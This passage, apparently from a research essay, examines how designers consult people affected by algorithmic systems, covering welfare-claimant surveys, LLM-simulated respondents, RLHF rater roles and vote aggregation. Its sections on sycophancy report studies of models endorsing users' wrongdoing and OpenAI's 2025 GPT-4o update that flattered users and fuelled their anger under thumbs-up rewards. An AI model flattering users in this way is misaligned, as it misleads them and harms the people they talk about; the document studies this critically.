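This is positive, and setting A is therefore better, only if v is less than 200/45, meaning that a wrongful delay counts for less than about 4.4 staff hours. If a delay counts for two staff hours, A is better by 110 hours, but if it counts for ten, B is better by 250.

Caseworkers can say how long the checks take, and the office's records may show how many delays were mistaken. But interviews with staff cannot supply the claimants' side of the exchange rate, because the claimants are the ones who go without the money. If the office relies on staff alone, v will depend on how much the staff care about claimants and how well they imagine what a delay is like for them. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about direct alignment, which takes other people into account only as far as the operator is altruistic. They warn that an operator who tries to be altruistic but misjudges what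 society wants becomes a dictator.

Claimants can express their losses in money instead of staff hours. If an hour of staff time costs the office $40, the threshold is about $178 per delay. Researchers can ask claimants what a delay cost them in late fees and interest, and what sum of money they would consider equal to the worry and lost time. Researchers don't need an exact value for v if it is clearly above or below the threshold.

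Choosing between settings A and B requires knowing the average harm per delay, which may be very different from the typical harm. Suppose 40 of the 45 delays each do harm equivalent to one staff hour, while the other five lead to evictions, each equivalent to 60 staff hours. The total is 340 hours, or about 7.6 per delay, so B is better even though most delayed claimants lose little. A researcher who spoke to only a few claimants could easily miss the evictions and recommend A.

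If caseworkers use the hours they save under setting A to process other claims sooner, some claimants also benefit, and the office should count those gains. Claimants might then disagree about which setting is better.

Adding up gains and losses is itself a moral choice. Korinek and Balwit describe a utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, and a Rawlsian rule, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. If the worst-off person is a claimant who would lose their home under setting A, then B is the better choice under the Rawlsian rule, however many staff hours A saves. The office can learn from interviews how a delay affects people, but interviews can't determine which rule it should adopt.

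### Having no say in a good design

Suppose the office consults only its staff and chooses setting B, which it would also have chosen after consulting claimants. If claimants are entitled to a say in the decision, the office has still wronged them, and improving the model cannot make up for that.

### When users speak for others

Users often share the concerns of indirect stakeholders or raise them on their behalf. The women watching the screen objected as often as the women in the plaza, and a police officer brought up racial profiling. In the child-protection workshops, a caseworker complained that agencies punish parents while giving foster families plenty of support. Several workers had been through investigations, and several parents had training or experience in social work.

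There is good reason to ask users about other people, but the results then depend on which users take part. The men at the screen raised far fewer concerns than the women. Users may also keep concerns to themselves. Stapleton and colleagues anonymised their participants' answers partly because workers might face retaliation for speaking freely, and a study run by their employer would give them even more reason to be careful.

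It may help to ask people before they start using a system. Men who only imagined the screen objected more than men who were watching it, and the answers of those who imagined it did not differ significantly from those of men in the plaza. With so few men in each group, this doesn't prove that the two groups had the same views. A team also needs separate evidence of how well people can guess the views of others before it relies on users to speak for anyone else.

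Even users who know about a harm may give it too little weight. A caseworker may mention wrongful delays in an interview and still prefer setting A, because it saves them time every working day and the delays happen to someone else.

### When asking users is enough

Studying only users is enough when the design choice has little effect on anyone else. An office choosing the text size on caseworkers' screens can ask just the caseworkers. The experimenters in the plaza building could study office workers alone to learn whether the screen reduced their stress, but they needed to ask passers-by about the camera, which a team looking only at the office might have considered harmless.

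A study of users alone can also be enough if the effects on others are already well known. If the benefits office has recently surveyed claimants about the harm delays cause them, it can use those results to compare settings A and B without repeating the survey. The office should be more careful with research that is old or about a different system. The plaza survey, for example, is weak evidence about how people today would feel about a camera that recognises faces.

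Finally, the law may already have settled the question that matters to people other than the users. If it requires the office to give written reasons for every refusal, designers don't need to ask claimants whether they want reasons, and can ask caseworkers how the software should help write them. But laws often set only a minimum. For example, a 30-day limit for deciding claims leaves open whether the office should save staff time by making more people wait until day 29.

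## Other people and simulations as proxies

Researchers who cannot reach benefit claimants can ask caseworkers, advocates or members of the public, who are easier to find, what claimants want. They can also prompt a language model to answer as a claimant at any time. A good proxy has to know what the affected people think and have a motive to report it accurately, even when the answer is unwelcome. If affected people are entitled to a say in the decision, they must also have authorised the proxy to speak for them.

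A proxy can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. A fraud investigator may know how claimants feel about unannounced home visits but have reasons not to say so. A claimant's sister may want the best for the claimant and still be wrong about whether she would rather wait longer or risk a refusal.

Hanna Pitkin distinguished between resembling people and acting for them. She defined representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to ...", a definition that *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) quotes. A former claimant on a software vendor's advisory board resembles claimants but may act for the vendor, which pays her fee. A welfare lawyer who has never been poor can act for claimants, because they tell her what they want and can dismiss her. Resemblance is a sign that a proxy may know what others think,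 but it doesn't give the proxy a motive to act for them or their authorisation to do so.

### Caseworkers and advocates

Caseworkers meet more claimants than almost anyone else. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, accept that this contact can teach staff a lot about people's difficulties, but warn that a technical outlook may lead staff to overemphasise certain measures of performance. Caseworkers also see only part of a claimant's life. They know that a payment was three weeks late but may never hear that the claimant borrowed from a neighbour to pay the rent. Their motives are mixed because a setting that delays more claims may save them work. Claimants also cannot choose or dismiss them. Caseworkers are therefore better proxies on how often the records are wrong than on how much a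 wrongful delay should count.

Advocacy groups usually have a stronger motive, and some are also authorised to speak for the people they represent. A claimants' union whose members elect its officers can fairly say it speaks for those members, though not for claimants who never joined. A charity lacks this authorisation if its trustees appoint one another.

United States federal agencies generally have to let anyone comment on a rule they propose, and these comments give some idea of how closely advocacy groups' concerns match ordinary people's. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to sort them by type of commenter and main concern. The environment was the main concern in 44% of advocacy groups' comments and 35% of individuals' comments. Costs and jobs were the main concern in 63% of industry's comments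 and 7% of individuals'. About a fifth of advocacy groups' comments would have to change category to match the individuals' distribution across all nine categories of concern, compared with about three quarters of industry's.

Of the six kinds of organisation in the data, advocacy groups were the most similar to individuals, but they gave less attention to public health (11% compared with 20%) and fairness (7% compared with 12%). The similarity may be overstated, because advocacy groups often write template comments for individuals to send. The researchers grouped near-identical texts together, but heavily edited copies may have remained. Two commenters who raise the same concern can also want opposite things.

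*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) cites research on how relatives and carers have spoken for autistic people. The carers tended to press for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Because the carers knew autistic people intimately and presumably meant well, a researcher who consulted only them would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

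### Asking the public about benefit claimants

Dong and colleagues tested how well the general public can stand in for benefit claimants. In three online experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants considered AI systems that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly refuse more people. In the first two experiments, they chose between a public servant and each AI system on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

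The US experiment used a sample that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Across 36 combinations, the AI was one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, and made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer from their own position or the other group's. People answering as claimants read that they were applying for a benefit, and those answering as non-claimants read that someone else in their city was applying.

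The UK experiment concerned Universal Credit and had roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants. It tested 20 combinations of time saved (up to three weeks of a four-week wait) and additional wrongful refusals (up to 20% more). This time, people who answered for the other group earned an extra 3p for each answer within five points of that group's real average.

| | United States, February 2022 | United Kingdom, September 2022 |
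|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Non-claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with claimants' | 5.9 points higher | 5.7 points higher |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' willingness | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

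Claimants in both countries were less willing to accept AI. The difference ranged from almost nothing to 12.8 points in the US and 8.7 points in the UK, depending on the combination.

Non-claimants seem to have gone wrong by assuming that claimants' views were close to their own. In the US, their predictions were on average 6.4 points above claimants' real answers, and their own willingness was 5.9 points above those answers. In the UK, where they could earn money for accuracy, they predicted that claimants would be about 1.5 points less willing than non-claimants were, but the real difference was 5.7 points.

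The researchers also found no credible evidence that UK non-claimants made better predictions if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew any claimants or expected to claim soon. Researchers should therefore not assume that a former claimant, or a claimant's friend, will be an accurate proxy.

Claimants judged a decision about themselves, while non-claimants judged one about a stranger. This difference in wording may not explain much of the gap between the groups, because US non-claimants gave nearly the same answers when they imagined that the application was their own. Imagining the position was therefore not enough to reproduce the claimants' view.

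The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants is uneven. It is clearest in the UK, where the researchers had predicted that non-claimants would do badly. In the US, both groups made significant errors of similar size. The researchers did not preregister the US study, and *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, a 2024 preprint, describes that study's analyses as exploratory.

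In the third experiment, in December 2024, 800 Americans (half of them claimants) chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and errors. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups weighted errors almost equally. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and errors. Claimants were roughly right about how much non-claimants cared about speed but underestimated their concern about errors.

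The result for speed is the most useful one for designers. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have priorities above speed that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the experiments did not ask what these were. An outsider might well assume that people waiting for money care most about getting it quickly, and would then recommend a faster, less accurate system on their behalf.

### What pooling does to the answer

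The gap between the groups shows how far the average from a survey of the general public can mislead. If claimants make up a share p of the sample and non-claimants score g points higher, the pooled average exceeds the claimants' own average by:

(1 − p) × g

In the US sample, the error is 0.8 × 5.9, or 4.7 points. It would be about 3 points if half the sample were claimants, and 5.8 points in a city where only 2% of adults claimed. A larger sample of the same population would not reduce the error, because the sample represents the public correctly but not claimants.

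An error of 4.7 points on a 100-point scale is small compared with the differences between individuals. When UK participants rated an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a 5.7-point gap between claimants and non-claimants means that a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing to use AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time.

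The error changes a decision only when the pooled average is close to the threshold for that decision. Suppose an agency will adopt the AI if average willingness is above 50. If the pooled average is 65, the claimants' average is about 60, and the agency would adopt the AI either way. If the pooled average is 52, the claimants' average is about 47, and the agency would adopt a system that claimants on balance oppose. The two averages lead to different decisions whenever the pooled average is between 50 and 54.7.

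A modest difference in preferences can also affect people when agencies choose how to set up a system. In the third experiment, claimants would accept about 0.2% more wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in waiting time, and non-claimants about 0.3% more. Participants were told to assume that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly refused 30% of people. If an AI cut the wait by 30%, to 28 days, claimants would accept a wrongful refusal rate of about 31.8%, and non-claimants about 32.7%. At the non-claimants' rate, the system would wrongly refuse about 90 more of every 10,000 eligible applicants.

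All these figures come from Prolific participants judging imaginary systems. Claimants who rarely go online, or who have already lost a payment because of an algorithm, might differ from non-claimants by more than six points. The experiments are better evidence that outsiders misjudge claimants than of the exact size of the mistake.

### Standpoint theory and its limits

Dong and colleagues connect their results to laboratory findings that people who have power, or feel they do, struggle to take other people's perspectives. They also cite sociologists who argue that marginalised groups have more opportunity and more reason to learn how dominant groups think. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and social scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, similarly holds that people in subordinate positions can learn things about society that people in dominant positions tend to miss.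 For example, a claimant has to learn what officials find credible to get paid, but an official can do the job without learning how a claimant gets through the last week of the month.

The UK results fit this account, but they could also be explained more simply by exposure. Claimants constantly come across non-claimants' opinions of the benefit system in the news and in conversation, while non-claimants seldom hear from claimants. The third experiment, in which claimants misjudged how much others cared about errors, counts against claimants having a general ability to understand the other group. Many standpoint theorists would not expect one, because they think the insight comes from reflecting with others on a shared position, not automatically from being in it.

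A common objection to standpoint theory is that members of a group don't all share the same view. Claimants include people between jobs, carers and people too ill to work, who may disagree about how long they can wait for a decision. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that treating women as a single group hides differences between Black and white women. The welfare experiments support the objection, since a great many claimants were more willing to use AI than the average non-claimant.

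The objection is a good reason not to let one claimant speak for the rest. That claimant is also a proxy, who resembles the others but may not know their views or have their authorisation. But the objection does not justify replacing claimants with outsiders, who disagree among themselves just as much and whose average answer is further from the right one. Researchers can address it by asking many claimants and reporting the range of their answers.

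### The case for simulated respondents and the case against

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for using AI in place of human participants, from 13 research papers and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight lower cost, eight greater diversity and six protecting people from harm. These reasons are especially strong for indirect stakeholders. For example, a chatbot developer cannot easily find people who are hiding from a violent former partner, and an interview could distress or endanger them. The developer can instead ask a model to answer as such a person and get a response within seconds.

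Agnew and colleagues take these motives seriously, particularly for researchers with little funding. Their practical objections are that models make things up, reflect attitudes from when their training data was written, represent minority opinions poorly, and cannot supply evidence such as facial expressions or reaction times. They accept that technical progress may solve all these problems.

Their other objections would apply even to an accurate simulation. Human participants can withhold data, drop out, express discontent or report an unethical study to a journalist or regulator. If a model replaces them, those powers pass to the developer. Nobody has authorised the model to represent the people it imitates, and they cannot correct or replace it.

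Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers understand an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. In their example, an alien appears in a laboratory and nudges the mouse, pressing its buttons, and the computer records a preference for one website design over another. The researcher has no grounds for thinking that the recorded response expresses a preference. The same may be true of a model's rating.

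Ordinary consultation also gives participants little power, as someone who favours simulation could point out. But even a powerless interviewee can tell the researchers that they are asking the wrong question, and parents did so in the child-protection workshops. The argument about the alien is weaker, because a researcher need not know whether a model prefers anything if its answers reliably predict what claimants would say. Researchers have to test whether a model can do this.

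### How closely models match the people they imitate

Writers seldom state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who is not blind. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that a text-based model asked to speak as a member of a group would sound like an outsider imitating one. They recruited 3,200 people, asked some to answer questions as themselves and others to answer as members of a group they did not belong to, and compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023.

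On questions about what life is like for the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 repeatedly mentioned that it could not see pictures of the border. If this result holds for claimants, a simulated claimant would repeat the mistakes that non-claimants made in the welfare experiments.

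Models may also make people's lives sound better than they are. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three older models to write social media posts as people with various disabilities and compared these with posts by disabled people on Reddit. The models' posts were much more upbeat and played down the difficulties that real people described, which are usually what a design team is looking for. Some of the difference could come from the comparison group, since people who post on Reddit about a disability may be having a harder time than most.

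Newer tests use large surveys to compare a model's answers with those of thousands of real people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. They compared the models with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar details. On American social attitudes, the best models only matched the table. On values across 63 countries, all four did worse than the table by 11 to 22 percentage points.

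The models also exaggerated how much a person's identity determines their opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. At least half the time, the models picked the wrong group as the one that held an attitude most strongly. A team that used the models to decide whose objections to investigate could easily interview the wrong people.

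A model can get the overall average right while attributing opinions to the wrong groups. If a model swapped the two groups in a balanced version of the welfare study, making claimants 5.9 points more willing to use AI than non-claimants, the pooled average would still be correct, but the difference between the groups would be reversed. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of scores designed to detect this. One score measures how close the model comes to each group's answers. Another, called structure, measures whether the same pairs of groups are alike or different in the model as in reality, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

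Across 164 tests with models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the median score was 0.83 for closeness but only 0.06 for structure. The researchers also trained some of the models on survey data from Germany or Mexico. Training on Mexican data brought the models closer to the average Mexican answer but did not improve how they represented differences between Mexicans.

### Simulations built from interviews

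The most encouraging results come from models given much more information about each person than demographics. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5) recruited 1,052 Americans for a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer. With demographic details alone, it was right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview and survey material, it was right 72.8% of the time. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so the added material closed well over half the gap between the model's demographics-only accuracy and participants' own consistency.

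The rich material also made the simulations fairer. In the study by Park and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy gap between educational groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had found that simulations were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which is a serious fault in a proxy for benefit claimants.

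But these simulations depend on real interviews with the people they imitate. They could help a team that has already interviewed 200 claimants and later wants a rough idea of how those people would answer a new question, but not a team that hasn't found any claimants. Removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the interviews need not be long.

### Simulated comments on real regulations

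Surveys ask people to choose between given answers, whereas design studies often need people to raise problems that nobody has thought of. Spangher and colleagues used the rulemaking comments to test models on this. They asked models how 558 sets of proposed regulations should change, and compared the models' points with those of real commenters. In the basic version of the test, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one that a real commenter had made, although the models imitated the commenters' writing style much better.

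The researchers also told the models to write as seven kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or an affected individual. With these personas, GPT-5's comments covered 60% of the points that real people had made, up from 38% without them, mostly because it wrote far more. About four in five of its points still matched nothing in the real comments. Some of those may have been good points that everyone had missed, since the test measures only how well the model's points match the real ones. But a team relying on the model would have missed 40% of the points people made and couldn't have told which of the model's points anyone cared about.

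The models were weakest on the kinds of comment that affected people are best placed to make. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of real claims but 0.8% of those by GPT-5 mini. Real commenters opposed a proposal outright in 30.4% of their claims, compared with 5.1% for the model. The model nearly always suggested modifications instead, so an agency that relied on this kind of simulated consultation would rarely see a call to abandon its plan.

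Most of the models also agreed least with labour unions, and often most with government bodies. Human commenters tended to disagree with the unions too, but less than the models did. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models', and telling a model to write as a union did little to change its arguments. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and later ones may do better. The gap between its agreement with unions (61%) and with industry (68%) was already much smaller than for some older models.

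Giving GPT-5 facts and evidence from other public comments raised the share of its points that matched real ones from 18% to 25%, more than any persona did. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information about what these groups want, and that telling them to speak for a group cannot supply it. The interview study supports this conclusion, since the model improved when it was given people's own words.

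### When a proxy is worth using

A model can still be useful before anyone has spoken to claimants. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that policymakers could use simulations to identify who might experience a proposal differently and to anticipate objections, provided that affected people can correct the results and contest their use. A benefits team could ask a model for fifty ways a fraud check might go wrong and use the list to prepare its interviews, losing little if forty of them were irrelevant. Caseworkers and advocates can add to the same list. Relying on the model, caseworkers or advocates to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in exchange for faster decisions would be much riskier.

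To find out whether a proxy can be trusted with a question like that, the team has to ask some claimants the same question and compare the answers. For a single decision, the team then no longer needs the proxy, because it has the claimants' own answers. The check is worthwhile only if the team has many similar questions, and the team has to repeat it when the system or the claimants' circumstances change.

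## User feedback as a proxy

Chatbot developers collect far more opinions than a survey could. They pay raters to compare replies, and they record when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, come back the next day or complain. This feedback helps shape how a system behaves towards everyone, including people who never see its replies. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry message from their sister can rate the advice, but the sister can't. The ratings reflect her interests only as far as the people giving them think about her.

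### How ratings become behaviour

The dominant way of turning ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. Raters compare several outputs and rank them by some criterion, such as which is more helpful.
2. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority.
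3. The developer uses the results to fit a reward model, a program that can give any output a score.
4. The developer adjusts the AI so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the AI directly on the comparisons. Both kinds usually assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also use:

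P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is how good the rater finds output a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rater finds the two outputs equally good, they have a 50% chance of choosing either one. If they find a better by one point, they have a 73% chance of choosing it. The developer sees only the choices and infers the scores from them. If raters prefer a 73% of the time, the reward model should score a one point higher than b.

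Now suppose that r = u + λv, where u is the user's benefit from a reply, v is the reply's effect on a third party, and λ (lambda) is how far raters count that effect. A rater with λ = 0 ignores the sister, and one with λ = 1 counts her as much as the user. In an invented example, reply a tells the user that the sister is being unreasonable (u = 3, v = −4). Reply b also raises how she might see the quarrel (u = 2, v = 1). The difference in r is 1 − 5λ, which gives these results:

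| λ | r(a) − r(b) | Chance that a rater prefers a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | −4 | 2% |

If the user and the sister count equally, b is clearly better, with a total of 3 compared with −1 for a. But raters who give the sister less than a fifth of the user's weight will mostly choose a, and the AI will learn to favor the user. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it will have direct alignment without social alignment.

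More raters of the same kind would not change this. With λ = 0, the share preferring a has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points after 100 comparisons and about 0.4 points after 10,000. The developer becomes more certain that the share is 73%, but the share doesn't move towards 27%, because the new raters have the same λ as the old ones.

The last step of training can also magnify a modest preference among raters. The AI learns to give replies that score highly, so a reply that 73% of raters favour may become the one it nearly always gives. The size of this effect depends on how tightly the developer limits changes to the model.

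### What a comparison cannot reveal

Comparisons alone don't give a developer enough information to measure λ and correct for it. Raters would prefer a 62% of the time if they had a λ of 0.1, but also if they ignored the sister completely and thought a was only half a point better for the user. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, make a similar criticism of pairwise ratings, which don't let people separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. The ratings also omit people's reasons.

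A developer could ask raters separately which reply is better for the user and which is better for the other person. Their answers would show whether they had noticed a conflict. But raters would still be guessing about the other person, and in the welfare experiments, outsiders often guessed wrong about what affected people wanted.

Even sincere raters may not have a settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often make up an answer on the spot, particularly to questions about values. In two sets of rating data, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so averaging over more people would not cancel it out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers most need stable answers on judgments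 such as whether a third party would be harmed.

### What users reward

Several experiments have tested whether users favour replies that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Some of the comparisons used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer on 51% of the posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

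The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They still trusted the sycophantic AI more and preferred it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe one of these experiments in more detail in a preprint with the same title. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with an AI, which was sycophantic for some participants and not for others. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider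 that person's perspective.

Users who care about others may still give these ratings, because a flattering reply can change what they believe about the harm. Suppose a rater with a λ of 0.4 normally chooses the one-sided reply over the balanced one 27% of the time. If the one-sided reply persuades the rater that its effect on the sister is −1 instead of −4, that figure rises to 55%. The rater cares about the sister as much as before, but the reply has influenced the judgment the developer uses to score it.

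The evidence of harm to the other person is less clear than the evidence of users' approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made participants blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. These results may differ from those of Cheng and colleagues partly because the comparisons were different. The neutral AI was meant to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, whereas the non-sycophantic replies in one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues told the user they were in the wrong. All these results come from the people using the AI, so they can't show how the other party to a quarrel fared.

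Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. A developer who followed the majority would therefore not serve the substantial minority whose feedback would favor a different AI.

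### The GPT-4o update

None of these experiments trained a model on the participants' ratings, but OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests what can happen when a developer does. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

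OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a combination of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

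A hypothetical example shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores the balanced reply one point higher than the flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply one point higher. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and user feedback has 40%, the balanced reply scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the weights change to 45% and 55%, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher.

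OpenAI's checks did not stop the release, partly because some of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and found good results in their clicks, their choices between replies and how much they used the system. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, who don't include someone looking for sympathy after a quarrel.

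This is one company's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. The account covers risks to users, such as emotional dependence, but not risks to the people they talk about. It is good evidence that user approval can push a model in a direction its developer did not intend, but it is not evidence that the people users talked about were harmed.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier post about the case, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may well improve the advice, since users who lose a friend by following flattering advice may eventually think less of the chatbot. But long-term satisfaction is still the user's satisfaction, so it measures u better and reflects v only where the harm to someone else eventually affects the user.

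### What raters could stand for

Whether feedback is a good proxy depends on what the developer wants it to represent. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers used raters this way in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, and said they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tested prospective raters partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters chosen this way give the sister's interests as much weight as the developer thinks they should have. Adding raters from more backgrounds would not help her, because the developer can overrule any answer it disagrees with.

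In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it does not already know, such as whether a medical dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. For questions of fact, the developer needs raters with relevant knowledge. Coyne draws on standpoint theory to argue that often only people in the right position can anticipate how a decision will harm them, so the raters should be diverse even if this makes them less representative of the population. To learn how one-sided advice affects the people it concerns, a developer would ask people who have been affected by it. A user's thumbs-up is good evidence that the user was pleased but weak evidence of anything else.

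In the authority role, raters' choices count because of who the raters are, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne thinks a single rater has no such authority. A randomly chosen, representative group could have some, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. People who happen to click a feedback button meet neither condition, because they weren't chosen at random and the developer can ignore them.

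Each role requires a different group of raters, which creates a problem for people whom a system affects in unusual ways. A random sample of the public might have the authority to decide whether a chatbot may help find a private person's address. But the sample would probably include few people hiding from a violent former partner, so it would provide little evidence of what they fear.

Coyne proposes splitting the rating task into parts, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. A developer might decide on tone itself, consult doctors about doses and ask a representative group about political controversies. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each part counts in the final score. Coyne accepts that this is another question of the same kind, for which the developer must again choose one of the three roles.

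He also warns developers against describing one role while using another. If a company screens out raters who disagree with it and then says the public shaped its model, it appears to have shared responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control. Saying "our users prefer it" can similarly mislead when the person objecting isn't a user.

### Choosing whom to ask

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that, ideally, the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect would count, not just those of its users. Developers can't ask everyone, so they need a smaller group whose feedback would lead to roughly the same result.

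Several ways have been suggested to choose the people who give feedback. A developer could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or divide the population into groups and sample from each. Affected people could also elect representatives or pass their right to give feedback to someone they trust. For small children and others who can't easily express a preference, the developer could appoint people to speak for them. In practice, developers have mostly used a much simpler method, recruiting raters through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled answers of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences.

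A representative sample would still not be enough for the sister. Suppose some raters are people in her position who judge the replies only by their effect on themselves. They would prefer the one-sided reply less than 1% of the time. If the other raters have a λ of 0, people in the sister's position must make up about 32% of the pool before the balanced reply wins a majority. Few groups of indirect stakeholders make up that much of any population. The sister loses five points from the one-sided reply while the user gains only one, but she can express no more than a near-certain preference in a single comparison.

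The method of combining answers matters too. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, A, B and C:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, C wins with 25 points. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes go to their next choice, A wins. A third method compares the options in pairs and, when the results form a cycle, ignores the narrowest victory, so B wins. A developer that fits one reward model to everyone's answers is also choosing a method like these, usually without saying so.

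### Measuring one person's effect on another

Wojtowicz and colleagues have proposed a measure of how much it matters to one person that another took part. They compare a model trained on everyone's answers with a model trained on everyone's except person n's:

Γ(n, m) = U_m(model trained with n) − U_m(model trained without n)

U_m is how well the model's choices serve person m. If Γ is positive, m is better off because n took part, and if it is negative, m is worse off.

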